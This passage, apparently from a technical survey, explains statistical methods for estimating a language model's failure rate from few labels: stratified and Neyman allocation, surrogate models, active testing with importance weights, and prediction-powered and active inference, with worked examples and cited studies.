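Neyman allocation needs the standard deviation in each stratum, which depends on the failure rate the evaluator is trying to measure. The evaluator can first run a pilot on a few items from each stratum to estimate the standard deviations, then use those estimates to allocate the rest of the budget.

A small pilot can lead to a very poor allocation of tests when failures are rare. Suppose the evaluator begins with 20 ordinary and 20 risky prompts. The chance that all 20 ordinary prompts pass is 82%. Their estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns the other 160 tests to the risky group. The ordinary group, which makes up 90% of the pool, is left with 20 tests and an estimated failure rate of zero. The overall estimate would typically be 3.0%, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 3.7%, which excludes the true rate.

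Weighting by stratum size does not fix this. If the pilot finds no failures in the ordinary group, that group gets no more tests and its estimated failure rate stays at zero. If the pilot does find a failure there, the group gets many more tests, which tend to bring its high estimate down. Averaged over all possible pilots, the overall estimate is about 3.3% instead of 3.9%.

Economists have studied the same problem in experiments that compare two treatments. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) notes that if one treatment's standard deviation in the pilot is zero, that treatment gets no observations in the main experiment. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an equal split, especially when the two standard deviations are similar or when rare, extreme outcomes, such as a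 failure that occurs once in 100 tests, account for much of the variation.

Morikawa and colleagues measured how allocating labels from a small pilot affected accuracy on a classifier of online comments, with strata based on how confident the classifier was. Its error rate ranged from 2% in the most confident fifth of comments to 31% in the least confident. They compared each method's mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, with that of Neyman allocation using the true standard deviations. Allocation from a small pilot had a mean squared error 1.3 times as large with 100 labels and 15.7 times as large with 2,000. Giving every stratum the same number of labels never made it more than 1.21 times as large.

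Their own method allows for the uncertainty in a small pilot. Before each test, it randomly draws a plausible variance for every stratum, from a range that is wide when the stratum has had few tests. It then picks the stratum where another test would help most if those variances were correct. A stratum with a clean pilot therefore still gets more tests. On the same comments, the method stayed within about 8% of the ideal.

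A pilot can also be a poor use of the budget even if the analyst avoids the bias. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, with 250 human labels for each. When they set the allocation from pilot results and then pooled all the labels, the bias reached 1.83 points, and 95% intervals contained the true value only 75–91% of the time. The bias disappears if the analyst counts the pilot items as known and uses only the later labels to estimate the rest of each stratum. But on all 19 systems, this did no better than sampling proportionally without a pilot.

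### Using a smaller model to set the allocation

The other remedy is to use a surrogate model, a cheaper model that helps the evaluator guess where results will vary. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, after finding that weighting items one by one did no better than uniform random sampling. Their method has four steps.

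1. The surrogate answers every question in the pool ten times. The evaluator groups answers with the same meaning and computes the semantic entropy, −Σ q ln q, where q is the share of the answers in each group. If all ten agree, the entropy is 0. If they split six to four it is 0.67, and if all ten differ it is 2.30.
2. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum. The evaluator sorts the others by entropy and cuts them into four strata of equal size.
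3. For each stratum, the evaluator takes the share of answers in the largest group for each question and averages it over the questions, which gives cₕ. The number of tests is then proportional to Nₕ × (√(cₕ(1 − cₕ)) + 0.75), where Nₕ is the number of questions in the stratum. Every stratum gets at least one test.
4. The evaluator draws the tests at random within each stratum, runs them on the tested model and weights the results by stratum size.

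The square root stands in for the unknown standard deviation. It can be a poor guess, because it measures how much the surrogate's answers disagree rather than how often the tested model is wrong. A bad surrogate makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the evaluator fixes the allocation before seeing any result from the tested model and knows every question's chance of being selected.

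Liu and colleagues tried the method on four benchmarks whose correct answers they already had, repeating each selection 3,000 times. With 70 labels, its mean squared error was up to 28% lower than that of uniform random sampling, which corresponds to a standard error about 15% lower. The next table gives the number of labels each method needed for the same precision. On average, their method needed 22.9% fewer.

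| Benchmark | Questions | Surrogate → tested model | Uniform | Stratified | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 3,000 | Qwen-3.5 4B → 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | 12,032 | Qwen-3.5 2B → 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | GPT-5.4 Nano → GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 4,329 | Qwen-3-VL 2B → 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

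Saving 56 labels on MMLU-Redux took 30,000 surrogate answers. That is worthwhile if an expert has to grade each answer, but not if a program can. On all four benchmarks, a program can extract and compare the answers. The paper leaves open-ended text, which most safety tests produce, to future work.

The offset of 0.75 keeps the method close to proportional allocation. The square root lies between 0 and 0.5, so the factor in brackets lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and a question in one stratum can be at most 1.67 times as likely to be selected as a question in another. In the worked example, Neyman allocation makes a risky prompt 4.6 times as likely to be selected as an ordinary one. Adding an offset of 0.75 to the true standard deviations would reduce that ratio to 1.4 and split the 200 tests into 173 and 27. The standard error would be 1.11 points, about halfway between the standard errors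 under proportional and Neyman allocation.

It is unclear how much the unequal allocation helped in practice. In a separate comparison on MMLU-Redux, averaged over five budgets, the mean squared error was 91.4% of that under uniform sampling with proportional allocation, 83.7% with the method and 82.8% with the true standard deviations. But an offset of 5, which makes the allocation almost proportional, gave 87.6%, and with 100 labels the method appeared to beat the theoretical optimum. Chance or rounding probably explains part of the gap between the method and proportional allocation.

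The offset is a reasonable precaution, because a surrogate can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low. Liu, Zou and colleagues allocated labels according to an automatic judge's uncertainty, without an offset. Compared with proportional allocation, the mean squared error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by as much as 49.5%, but rose by 71.7% for one system. The judge rated every answer in that system's top stratum as almost certainly supported by the evidence, so the formula cut the stratum's labels from 25 to five. Human graders found that only 77% of those answers were supported. With an offset of 0.75, every stratum gets at least 60% of its proportional share, apart from rounding.

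Better estimates of individual systems did not lead to better rankings either. The judge-based allocation identified the best of the 19 systems in 97.2% of repeated trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation. Liu, Zou and colleagues therefore recommend that a team without relevant past labels divide its items into five to ten strata by automatic score and sample them proportionally. In their eight comparisons based on human preferences, ignoring the scores gave a mean squared error 7–62% higher than this procedure did.

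### Grouping tests by the model's internal state

*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) groups prompts by the tested model's internal activity. It records the activity in one of the model's middle layers just before the model starts to answer each prompt, then uses a version of k-means to divide the prompts into clusters of equal size. After running two tests in each cluster, it repeatedly picks a cluster for the next test, favouring large clusters, clusters with varied results and clusters with few tests so far.

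Within the chosen cluster, AcTracer picks the item that brings the confidence scores of the selected items closest to those of the whole cluster, so that the sample has a similar mix of high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Huang and colleagues compared AcTracer with five other selection methods on five models and eight tasks, and it had the lowest error in 26 of 32 combinations. The five methods did not include uniform random sampling, so these results don't show how much AcTracer improves on it.

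Liu and colleagues object that the method needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide, and that its estimate isn't guaranteed to be unbiased. There is no such guarantee because, within clusters, the earlier selections determine which item is chosen next, leaving no selection probabilities for the Horvitz-Thompson formula to divide by. Matching confidence scores helps only to the extent that confidence predicts failure. If a model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, the choice between them depends on something arbitrary, such as their order in the file, and the resulting error may not average out.

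A biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one if its estimates vary less, and replacing the matching step with a random draw increased AcTracer's error in most settings. But Huang and colleagues could measure that error only because they had labels for every item. An evaluator with a new pool and only 200 labels can't measure it, and the usual standard error doesn't include the bias.

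## Choosing each test from the results so far

Like AcTracer, active testing uses the results so far to choose the next test, but it draws each item at random with a known probability. The evaluator can use these probabilities to remove the bias that choosing tests this way adds to the estimate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues designed the method in *Active Testing* (2021) for cases where labels are expensive but running the tested model is cheap.

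1. The evaluator fits a surrogate model that predicts how the tested model will do on each item in the pool.
2. An acquisition function turns the predictions into a score for every untested item. The usual score is the expected loss. The loss measures how badly the tested model did on an item, and can be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, or a graded number.
3. The evaluator divides each score by the sum of all the scores, which gives selection probabilities, and draws one item at random with those probabilities.
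4. Someone labels the item. The evaluator records its loss and its selection probability.
5. The evaluator refits the surrogate with the new result and returns to step 2, until the budget runs out.

Suppose the pool has 1,000 prompts and only ten can be tested. Under uniform random sampling, each prompt has a 0.1% chance of being drawn first. Now suppose prompts are drawn in proportion to the surrogate's predicted failure probabilities, which sum to 40 across the pool. A prompt with a predicted probability of 40% has a 0.4/40 = 1% chance of being drawn first, ten times the uniform rate. A prompt with a predicted probability of 0.4% has a 0.01% chance, a tenth of the uniform rate. If the first test fails, the refitted surrogate will usually predict more failures on similar prompts, which makes them more likely to be drawn next.

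### Why the score is the expected loss

Suppose, for example, that an evaluator can test only one item from a pool of four, whose losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4 and average 0.5. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the average is the tested item's loss divided by the product of the pool size and that item's selection probability. Under uniform random sampling the probability is 1/4, so the estimate equals the tested item's loss, which ranges from 0.1 to 1.4.

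Now let the selection probabilities be proportional to the losses: 5%, 10%, 15% and 70%. If the evaluator draws the first item, the estimate is 0.1/(4 × 0.05) = 0.5. If they draw the last, it is 1.4/(4 × 0.7) = 0.5. Every item gives exactly the right answer. In general, if item i has loss Lᵢ and selection probability qᵢ, and the average loss is R, the estimate from one draw has

variance = (1/N²) × Σ Lᵢ²/qᵢ − R²

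which is zero when qᵢ is proportional to Lᵢ.

The losses aren't known in advance, so Kossen and colleagues use the surrogate's expected loss instead. They describe the true expected loss as the best anyone could hope for, which is right when the loss is predictable. When the surrogate gives only a probability of failure, Lᵢ² in the formula becomes its expected value, and the best selection probability is proportional to the square root of that value. For a pass-or-fail test with failure probability p, the best selection probability is therefore proportional to √p rather than p.

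The difference matters for the model that fails on 30% of risky prompts, which make up a tenth of the pool, and 1% of the others. With 200 tests, sampling in proportion to p selects about 154 risky prompts and 46 ordinary ones. The model passes all 46 ordinary prompts in 63% of samples, but each failure among them adds about two percentage points to the estimate. The standard error is 1.37 points, exactly the same as with uniform random sampling. Sampling in proportion to √p selects about 76 risky and 124 ordinary prompts and has a standard error of 0.99 points, close to the 0.96 from Neyman allocation. Kossen and colleagues did get better estimates of accuracy, which is also a pass-or-fail measure. One possible reason is that they gave every item a minimum chance of selection, which, like using √p, shifts tests towards items that look safe.

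### Weighting the results

As with Neyman allocation, a plain average of the results would be too high. Active testing corrects for this with the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth derived in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021). "Risk" is the statistical term for average loss.

estimate = (1/n) × Σ vₘLₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

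N is the size of the pool and n is the budget. For the mth of the n draws, Lₘ is the loss on the item drawn, qₘ is the probability of drawing it from the items still untested, and vₘ is its importance weight.

Just before draw m, N − m + 1 items are untested, so uniform random sampling would pick each with probability 1/(N − m + 1). The fraction 1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) is this uniform probability divided by the actual one, qₘ. It equals 0.1 for an item drawn at ten times the uniform rate, and 10 for an item drawn at a tenth of it. Subtracting 1 gives the adjustment to the weight's normal value of 1. The factor (N − n)/(N − m) scales down this adjustment. If the budget covers the whole pool, the factor is zero and every weight is 1, which is correct because nothing is left to estimate.

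The table gives the weights for the first draw from 1,000 prompts with a budget of ten, where the factor is 990/999. The last column shows how much a failure on each prompt would add to the estimated failure rate.

| Selection chance compared with uniform | Weight | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times | 0.11 | 1.1 points |
| Twice | 0.50 | 5.0 points |
| Equal | 1 | 10 points |
| A tenth | 9.9 | 99 points |
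| A hundredth | 99.1 | 991 points |

In the last row, the estimated failure rate exceeds 100%. The weights remove the bias, but a single estimate can still be far from the true rate. Evaluators therefore raise very small selection probabilities to a minimum before drawing tests.

LURE is a weighted average of n unbiased estimates of the pool's mean loss, one from each draw. At draw m, the evaluator has already measured m − 1 losses. Dividing the new loss by its selection probability gives an unbiased estimate of the total loss on all the items that were untested before the draw, for the same reason that the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is unbiased. Adding the known losses and dividing by N then gives the estimate for the pool.

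Farquhar and colleagues first tried a plain average of the estimates from each draw. This is also unbiased, but it counts early draws too heavily because their losses appear in every later estimate. If an evaluator tested all 1,000 prompts in a random order, the first would have a weight of 1.999 and the last a weight of 0.001, even though the evaluator would by then know the true average exactly. LURE gives later estimates more influence, so that each draw has an average weight of 1.

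The selection probabilities can depend on any result the evaluator already has, so refitting the surrogate after every label does not cause bias. An earlier paper, *Active Risk Estimation*, also weighted actively selected items and derived the selection probabilities that minimise the error. According to Kossen and colleagues, however, its method drew items with replacement, so it could use part of the testing budget on an item it had already tested.

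### Why the top-scored item is the wrong choice

LURE needs the evaluator to draw items at random, even when the scores show which item is most useful. If the evaluator always tests the item with the highest score, that item's selection probability is 1 and every other item's is 0. In the example, setting qₘ = 1 in the formula gives weights that fall from 0.010 at the first draw to 0.001 at the tenth. Even if all ten prompts fail, LURE then returns a failure rate of 0.55%, which is too low because those ten failures alone make up 1% of the pool.

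Changing the weights would not help, because the other 990 prompts could not have been selected. Farquhar and colleagues show that if a rule never selects certain items, the estimate falls short on average by the total loss on those items divided by N. This shortfall can't be calculated without testing those items.

They suggest two ways to make such a rule random. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that are all above zero but still favour high scores. The evaluator can also pick uniformly at random some of the time and take the top-scored item otherwise. Both methods remove the bias but can leave a lot of variance. If the evaluator picks at random 10% of the time, a budget of ten items includes one random pick on average. That pick has a weight of about 10, while the top-scored items have weights of around 0.01 or less, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one item. Another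 35% of runs have no random pick.

### How testing differs from learning

Active testing is based on active learning, in which engineers choose which examples to label for training a model. Many active-learning methods choose the example with the largest expected information gain, also called mutual information, which is how much a result is expected to reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. This criterion is also standard in Bayesian experimental design. For a surrogate made up of several models, this gain is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions.

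Suppose every model in the surrogate predicts a 50% chance of failure on prompt A. The result has the maximum entropy of one bit, but it can't show which model is right, so the information gain is zero. On prompt B, half of the models predict certain failure and the other half predict a certain pass. One test would show which half is right, so the information gain is one bit. Active learning would choose B and avoid A. Active testing would score both prompts equally, because each has an expected loss of 0.5. If 200 of the 1,000 prompts are like A, they cause about 100 failures, or ten percentage points of the failure rate, and an evaluator who rarely samples them will estimate that part of the rate badly.

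Kossen and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small image classifier. Choosing tests by mutual information gave larger errors than choosing them by the entropy of the classifier's predictions, which counts every kind of uncertainty.

Bias from active selection also does more harm in testing than in training. Farquhar and colleagues found that it can improve the training of large neural networks, because it partly offsets their tendency to fit the training examples too closely. In an evaluation, nothing offsets the bias. When Kossen and colleagues selected uncertain images and took a plain average of the losses, the classifier looked clearly worse than it was.

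### Finding a surrogate that notices different mistakes

The surrogate that takes the least computation is the tested model itself, whose confidence can serve as the prediction. But a model can be confident and wrong, and this surrogate's predictions always match those of the model it is supposed to check. Kossen and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 250 pictures of clothing and found that selecting tests by the classifier's own uncertainty did worse than uniform random sampling.

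Surrogates that the researchers refitted to the growing set of labels did better than random selection. The best was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that takes much less computation to train than a neural network. With so little data, it was about as accurate as the classifier, but it made different mistakes, so it could find items that the classifier got wrong with confidence.

With the usual 50,000 training images, Kossen and colleagues used ensembles as surrogates and did not refit them. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform random sampling on the two easier datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Larger networks and larger ensembles both improved the surrogate, but the number of networks seemed to matter more. Five ResNet-18s worked better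 than one ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same type.

### Filling in the untested items

LURE uses the surrogate only to choose items. An active surrogate estimator also uses it to calculate the result. The evaluator labels some items, refits the surrogate, and then averages its predicted loss over the whole pool:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ (predicted loss on item i)

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) gives three reasons to estimate performance from the surrogate's predictions instead of a weighted sum of observed losses. First, LURE draws its early items using a poorly informed surrogate, and their weights stay fixed even after the surrogate improves. Second, a weighted sum passes on any noise in the labels, which a fitted model can smooth out. Third, with no weights to calculate, the evaluator doesn't have to select at random and can always take the most useful item. An item is now useful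 if it improves the surrogate's predictions where they affect the estimate, which makes testing a kind of learning again.

The drawback is that errors in the surrogate go directly into the estimate. Suppose the surrogate predicts a 1% chance of failure for every prompt when the true failure rate is 3.9%. If the evaluator never refits it, the active surrogate estimator returns 1% whatever the labels are. Given the same predictions, LURE selects every prompt with equal probability, so it is equivalent to uniform random sampling and is right on average. Refitting can correct the surrogate, but only as far as the labelled prompts help predict the rest. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues) instead adds easily obtained predictions for the whole pool to LURE in a way that keeps the estimate unbiased.

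### Active testing of language models

Refitting a surrogate after every label is slow when the surrogate is a language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* that they could skip this step. They put up to 50 labelled examples in a language model's prompt (in-context learning) and used that model as a fixed surrogate, which has to process the pool only once. The selection probabilities then don't depend on the results, so an evaluator can also choose all the items at the start and have several people label them at once.

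The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The models classified sentences from film reviews, financial news and an extremist forum, and answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. They answered with a single word or letter, so the researchers could see the probability of each possible answer. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6.

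The acquisition function was the cross-entropy between the two models' predictions, which is the tested model's expected loss if the surrogate's probabilities are correct. Suppose the tested model gives "positive" a probability of 90%. If the surrogate also gives it 90%, the score is

−0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.33

If the surrogate gives it only 40%, the score is

−0.4 × ln 0.9 − 0.6 × ln 0.1 = 1.42

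The sentence on which the models disagree is therefore more than four times as likely to be selected.

Across four sentence-classification tasks and budgets of up to 400 labels, the squared estimation error was 32% lower than with uniform random sampling in the median case, which makes a typical error about 18% smaller. Uniform random sampling would need roughly 47% more labels to match this. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even for the version ten times its size, and so did Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google.

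On MMLU, active testing still beat uniform random sampling in most cases, but not when the tested model was the 70-billion-parameter version with examples in its prompt. Gemma was an especially good surrogate there. Berrada and colleagues suggest this is because Gemma comes from a different model family, an explanation that fits the random forest's earlier success.

The standard score requires the tested model to answer every item in the pool. That is acceptable when labels are the main cost, but not when each test is a long task for an expensive agent. Berrada and colleagues also tried scoring items by the surrogate's uncertainty alone, which requires the tested model to answer only the selected items, and the selection remained good. If the pool already has labels, the evaluator can instead score each item by the surrogate's own loss. This improved on uniform random sampling for three of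 the four classification tasks and roughly matched it on the fourth, financial news.

### When the label is wrong

The estimates were poor for one combination, the 70-billion-parameter surrogate and the 70-billion-parameter tested model on SST-2, the set of sentences from film reviews. Berrada and colleagues looked at the 45 sentences with a loss above 5, where the tested model gave the supposedly correct label a probability below 0.7%, and found that 75% of these labels were wrong. Of the 136 sentences with a loss above 3, 67% had wrong labels.

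A strong surrogate makes this problem worse. It makes much the same prediction as the tested model about such a sentence, so the sentence gets a low score and is unlikely to be selected. If the evaluator does draw it, they multiply its large loss by a large weight. The researchers never let a selection probability fall below a tenth of the uniform rate, so the weight could be about 10. With 100 labels, one sentence with a loss of 5 could add 0.5 to the estimated average loss. For comparison, a model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.11. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well in the same setting, probably because its predictions for these sentences were less certain, which gave them a higher chance of selection.

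Removing every sentence with a loss above 3 solved the problem, and removing only those above 5 reduced it. This helped diagnose the problem, but doing it in a real evaluation would make the tested model look better than it is. A third of the 136 labels were correct, so deleting those sentences removes about 45 of the model's worst mistakes. An evaluator with time should check the labels and correct only the wrong ones.

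### Error bars from a single run

An evaluator who runs active testing once also needs to know how far to trust the estimate. The usual standard error doesn't apply, because the method selects tests with unequal probabilities, which may depend on earlier results.

Berrada and colleagues estimate LURE's squared error with a bootstrap, which imitates repeated runs by resampling the results of a single run. The evaluator multiplies each loss by its weight, draws n of these weighted losses at random with replacement, and averages them. After 1,000 repetitions, the variance of the averages is the estimate. The method has no mathematical guarantee, because it treats the weighted losses as independent when they are not.

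The preprint gives two figures for how often approximate 95% intervals for the estimate's squared error contained the true error. Its introduction gives 88%. Its results section gives about 94% for most runs with at least 100 labels, and reports larger errors with fewer labels. The abstract of the version that Berrada and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference gives neither figure and calls the bootstrap "a useful indicator". The two figures don't show how often an interval around the estimated loss itself would contain the true loss.

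The bootstrap also can't account for anything the run never encountered. Suppose ten of the 1,000 prompts cause failures that the surrogate doesn't predict, and each is a tenth as likely to be selected as under uniform sampling. A run of 100 tests then has about a 90% chance of including none of the ten. If it includes none, the estimate is one point too low, and the resampled results contain no sign of the error. In most of the remaining runs, one of the ten appears with a weight of 9 or 10 and raises the estimate by 9 or 10 points.

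*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) presents Factorized Active Querying, a method for choosing questions that comes with a stronger guarantee. Over repeated runs, its 95% intervals contain the model's true accuracy on the question bank at least 95% of the time. Zhou, Ye and colleagues warn in *CELEUS* that such guarantees can fail if the evaluator keeps updating the interval and stops once it looks narrow enough.

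### Why it is harder with generated text

Most language models answer in sentences, so there is no short list of labels with a probability for each. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of using LURE in this setting. One scored each question by the surrogate's average uncertainty over the tokens, or pieces of words, in its answer. The other used semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement in meaning on which they later based their strata. Neither version beat uniform random sampling with 100 labels on each of four benchmarks.

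Uncertainty about tokens is a poor guide because a model can split its probability between different phrasings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". An easy question can therefore get a high uncertainty score. Language models also tend to be overconfident, so most of the scores fall in a narrow range. The surrogate's uncertainty was only moderately correlated with the tested model's.

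Semantic entropy solves the problem of phrasing but not the problem of weights. If the surrogate gives the same answer every time, the evaluator is very unlikely to draw the question, even though the tested model may get it wrong. If the evaluator does draw it and the model fails, that failure gets a huge weight. Liu and colleagues found that these mismatches were common enough to dominate the estimate, and concluded that LURE itself was at fault.

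However, their own method also weights results by selection probability. The important difference is its offset of 0.75, which keeps the selection chances, and therefore the weights, close together. LURE would have similarly even weights if the scores varied as little. The evaluator would then gain less from a good surrogate, but a bad one could do much less damage.

*Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) keeps LURE but changes the task. For each multiple-choice question, it finds the option that a model ranks second most likely and has GPT-4o turn the question and that option into a statement. The model then judges whether the statement is true or false. Every question therefore has the same two possible answers, which makes the uncertainties comparable. Using the second most likely option tests the model on the strongest alternative to its first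 choice.

The researchers tried nine acquisition functions with Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of questions: PubMedQA and MedQA, which are medical, and ARC, which covers school science. They added up the squared error over budgets from 5% to 50% of the pool. The best function reduced it by 39.6% compared with random selection, as a geometric mean over the three sets. It scores a statement by

−½ ln P(true) − ½ ln P(false)

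where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. According to the paper, this makes the selection rely less on answers in which the model is deceptively confident. The formula as printed does the reverse. It gives a score of 0.69 when the model is evenly divided and 2.31 when it is 99% sure, so it favours confident answers. It may work because the score can never fall below 0.69, which prevents any statement from having almost no chance of selection. Entropy, by comparison, falls from 0.69 to 0.06 between the same two cases.

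The next table compares four of the functions. Each figure is the error divided by the error under random selection, so a figure below 1 is an improvement. AG News, a set of news articles that the model sorts by subject, needs no conversion into statements.

| Acquisition function | PubMedQA | MedQA | ARC | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula above | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Formula above, combined with a surrogate | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.47 |
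| Entropy | 4.50 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 1.61 |
| Upper confidence bound | 5.23 | 1.62 | 1.19 | 0.46 |

Only two of the nine functions, the ones in the first two rows, beat random selection on average over the three sets of questions. The researchers identified them by comparing every estimate with the full set of labels, which an evaluator with a new pool doesn't have. An evaluator who chose the upper confidence bound because it had the lowest error on AG News would have had more than five times the error of random selection on PubMedQA.

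The method also needs a question with a list of options, so it doesn't extend directly to essays, conversations or the work of an agent. And judging a statement is a different test from answering the question it came from. Llama 3.1 8B answered 80% of the ARC questions correctly but judged only 74% of the statements correctly, while on MedQA it scored 59% on the questions and 64% on the statements. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model answers the original questions should use the statements only to choose which questions to grade.

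## Combining cheap predictions with a few checked results

Active testing uses a surrogate model's predictions to decide which items to test. An evaluator can also use predictions in the estimate itself, if they measure the predictions' average error and subtract it. In a safety evaluation, the predictor is often an automatic grader, a language model that reads each answer and flags apparent failures. The grader can read every answer in the pool, while human reviewers make fewer mistakes but may have time for only a few hundred.

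### Subtracting the average error

The evaluator runs the grader on the whole pool, draws some answers uniformly at random and has reviewers check those. Write fᵢ for the grader's verdict on answer i and yᵢ for the reviewers' verdict, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. With N answers in the pool and n checked,

estimate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ − (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)

where the first sum runs over the pool and the second over the checked answers. The first term is the grader's failure rate, and the second is its average error. In a random sample, that average error equals the pool's on average, so subtracting it leaves the pool's true failure rate. This holds however bad the grader is.

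Suppose the grader flags 6% of 10,000 answers as failures. In a random sample of 400 checked answers, it wrongly flagged ten (2.5%) and missed two failures (0.5%). It therefore overestimated the failure rate in the sample by 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 percentage points, and subtracting this from 6% gives a corrected rate of 4%.

The method has been popular since 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference, but *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians had the same formula in 1976.

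The gain in this example is modest. Only the second term depends on which answers the reviewers check. The error fᵢ − yᵢ is 1 or −1 for 3% of answers and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.03 − 0.02² = 0.0296, and the standard error is √(0.0296/400), or 0.86 percentage points. Without the grader, 400 checks would give a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96/400), or 0.98 points. Running the grader on 10,000 answers saves the reviewers about 120 checks.

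### Control variates

Rearranging the formula as ȳ − (f̄ − F) shows how to improve the estimate. Here ȳ and f̄ are the reviewers' and the grader's failure rates on the checked answers, and F is the grader's rate on the whole pool. If the grader flags 7% of the checked answers but only 6% of the pool, the sample happened to include too many answers that the grader flags. The reviewers' rate is therefore probably too high, and the formula lowers it by one percentage point. Statisticians call f̄ − F a control variate, which is a quantity with a known average (here zero) that tends to be too high or too low when the estimate being corrected is.

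A full point is too large an adjustment here. Of the 6% of answers that the grader flags, only 3.5% are failures, so an extra flagged answer in the sample adds about 0.58 failures compared with an unflagged one. The evaluator can multiply the adjustment by a factor λ:

estimate = ȳ − λ(f̄ − F)

variance = (Var(y) − 2λ Cov(f, y) + λ² Var(f))/n

The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(f, y)/Var(f). It then equals (1 − ρ²) Var(y)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the two verdicts. In the example, the best λ is 0.58 and ρ is 0.70, so the standard error falls to 0.70 points. Reviewers working without the grader would need about 785 checks to match that. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error by 13%, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it by 56%.

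Tuning λ matters most when failures are rare. Suppose 0.1% of answers are failures, and a grader catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of good answers. Subtracting the grader's full average error makes the standard error 3.2 times as large as ignoring the grader, because false flags outnumber failures by about ten to one. With the best λ, the standard error is only about 4% smaller than it would be without the grader.

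### Checking more where the predictor is unsure

The reviewers can also concentrate on answers that the grader is likely to have got wrong. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, call this active inference. Each answer has its own probability πᵢ of being checked, and the evaluator computes

estimate = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ)

where ξᵢ is 1 if a reviewer checks answer i and 0 otherwise. Since ξᵢ/πᵢ equals 1 on average, the two fᵢ terms cancel and yᵢ remains. This is the augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) estimator, which researchers also use to estimate the effects of medical treatments. "Propensity" is another word for selection probability. If every prediction is zero, AIPW becomes the Horvitz-Thompson estimator used for stratified samples. If every πᵢ is the same, it becomes the prediction-powered estimator. For a fixed pool with independent decisions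 about which answers to check, its variance is

(1/N²) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² × (1/πᵢ − 1)

so the reviewers should check an answer rarely only if the grader is very likely to be right about it.

Zrnic and Candès make πᵢ proportional to the predictor's uncertainty. When labels are numbers, such as a quality score, they train a second model to predict the size of the error. For yes-or-no labels, they use twice the probability that the predictor gives to its less likely answer, which is proportional to its estimated chance of error. In the example, the grader is wrong about 41.7% of flagged answers and 0.5% of the others. If the evaluator knew these rates, they could divide an expected 400 checks in several ways:

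| Checking probability | Flagged answers checked | Unflagged answers checked | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24 | 376 | 0.85 points |
| Proportional to the chance of error | 333 | 67 | 0.85 points |
| Half uniform, half proportional | 179 | 221 | 0.52 points |
| Proportional to its square root | 144 | 256 | 0.51 points |

It is better here to check predictions in proportion to the square root of their chance of error, as in active testing of pass-or-fail results. Checking in proportion to the chance itself brings no gain, but mixing it with uniform checking, as users of active inference usually do, works almost as well as the square root.

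In experiments with opinion surveys, census data and proteins, Zrnic and Candès sometimes saved 80% or more of the labels that a method without predictions needed. But the predictor's uncertainty estimates have to reflect its real errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) illustrates this problem using a predictor trained on too little data to estimate its uncertainty well, and proposes a more cautious sampling rule. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also call active inference brittle when these estimates are noisy. To address this, they learn a smooth rule that sets the probability of checking each item based on its uncertainty score.

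### Factorized Active Querying

The predictor can also be a statistical model fitted to earlier models' results. This is the approach of Factorized Active Querying, the method from *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*. It describes each earlier model by a short list of numbers u and each question by a list v of the same length, and assumes that

chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−u·v))

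where u·v multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A model with u = (2, −1) has an 82% chance on a question with v = (1, 0.5), because u·v is 1.5, but only a 25% chance on one with v = (0.2, 1.5). The fitting procedure finds the lists that best reproduce the earlier results. The entries might correspond to skills such as coding or legal knowledge, but nobody has to name them.

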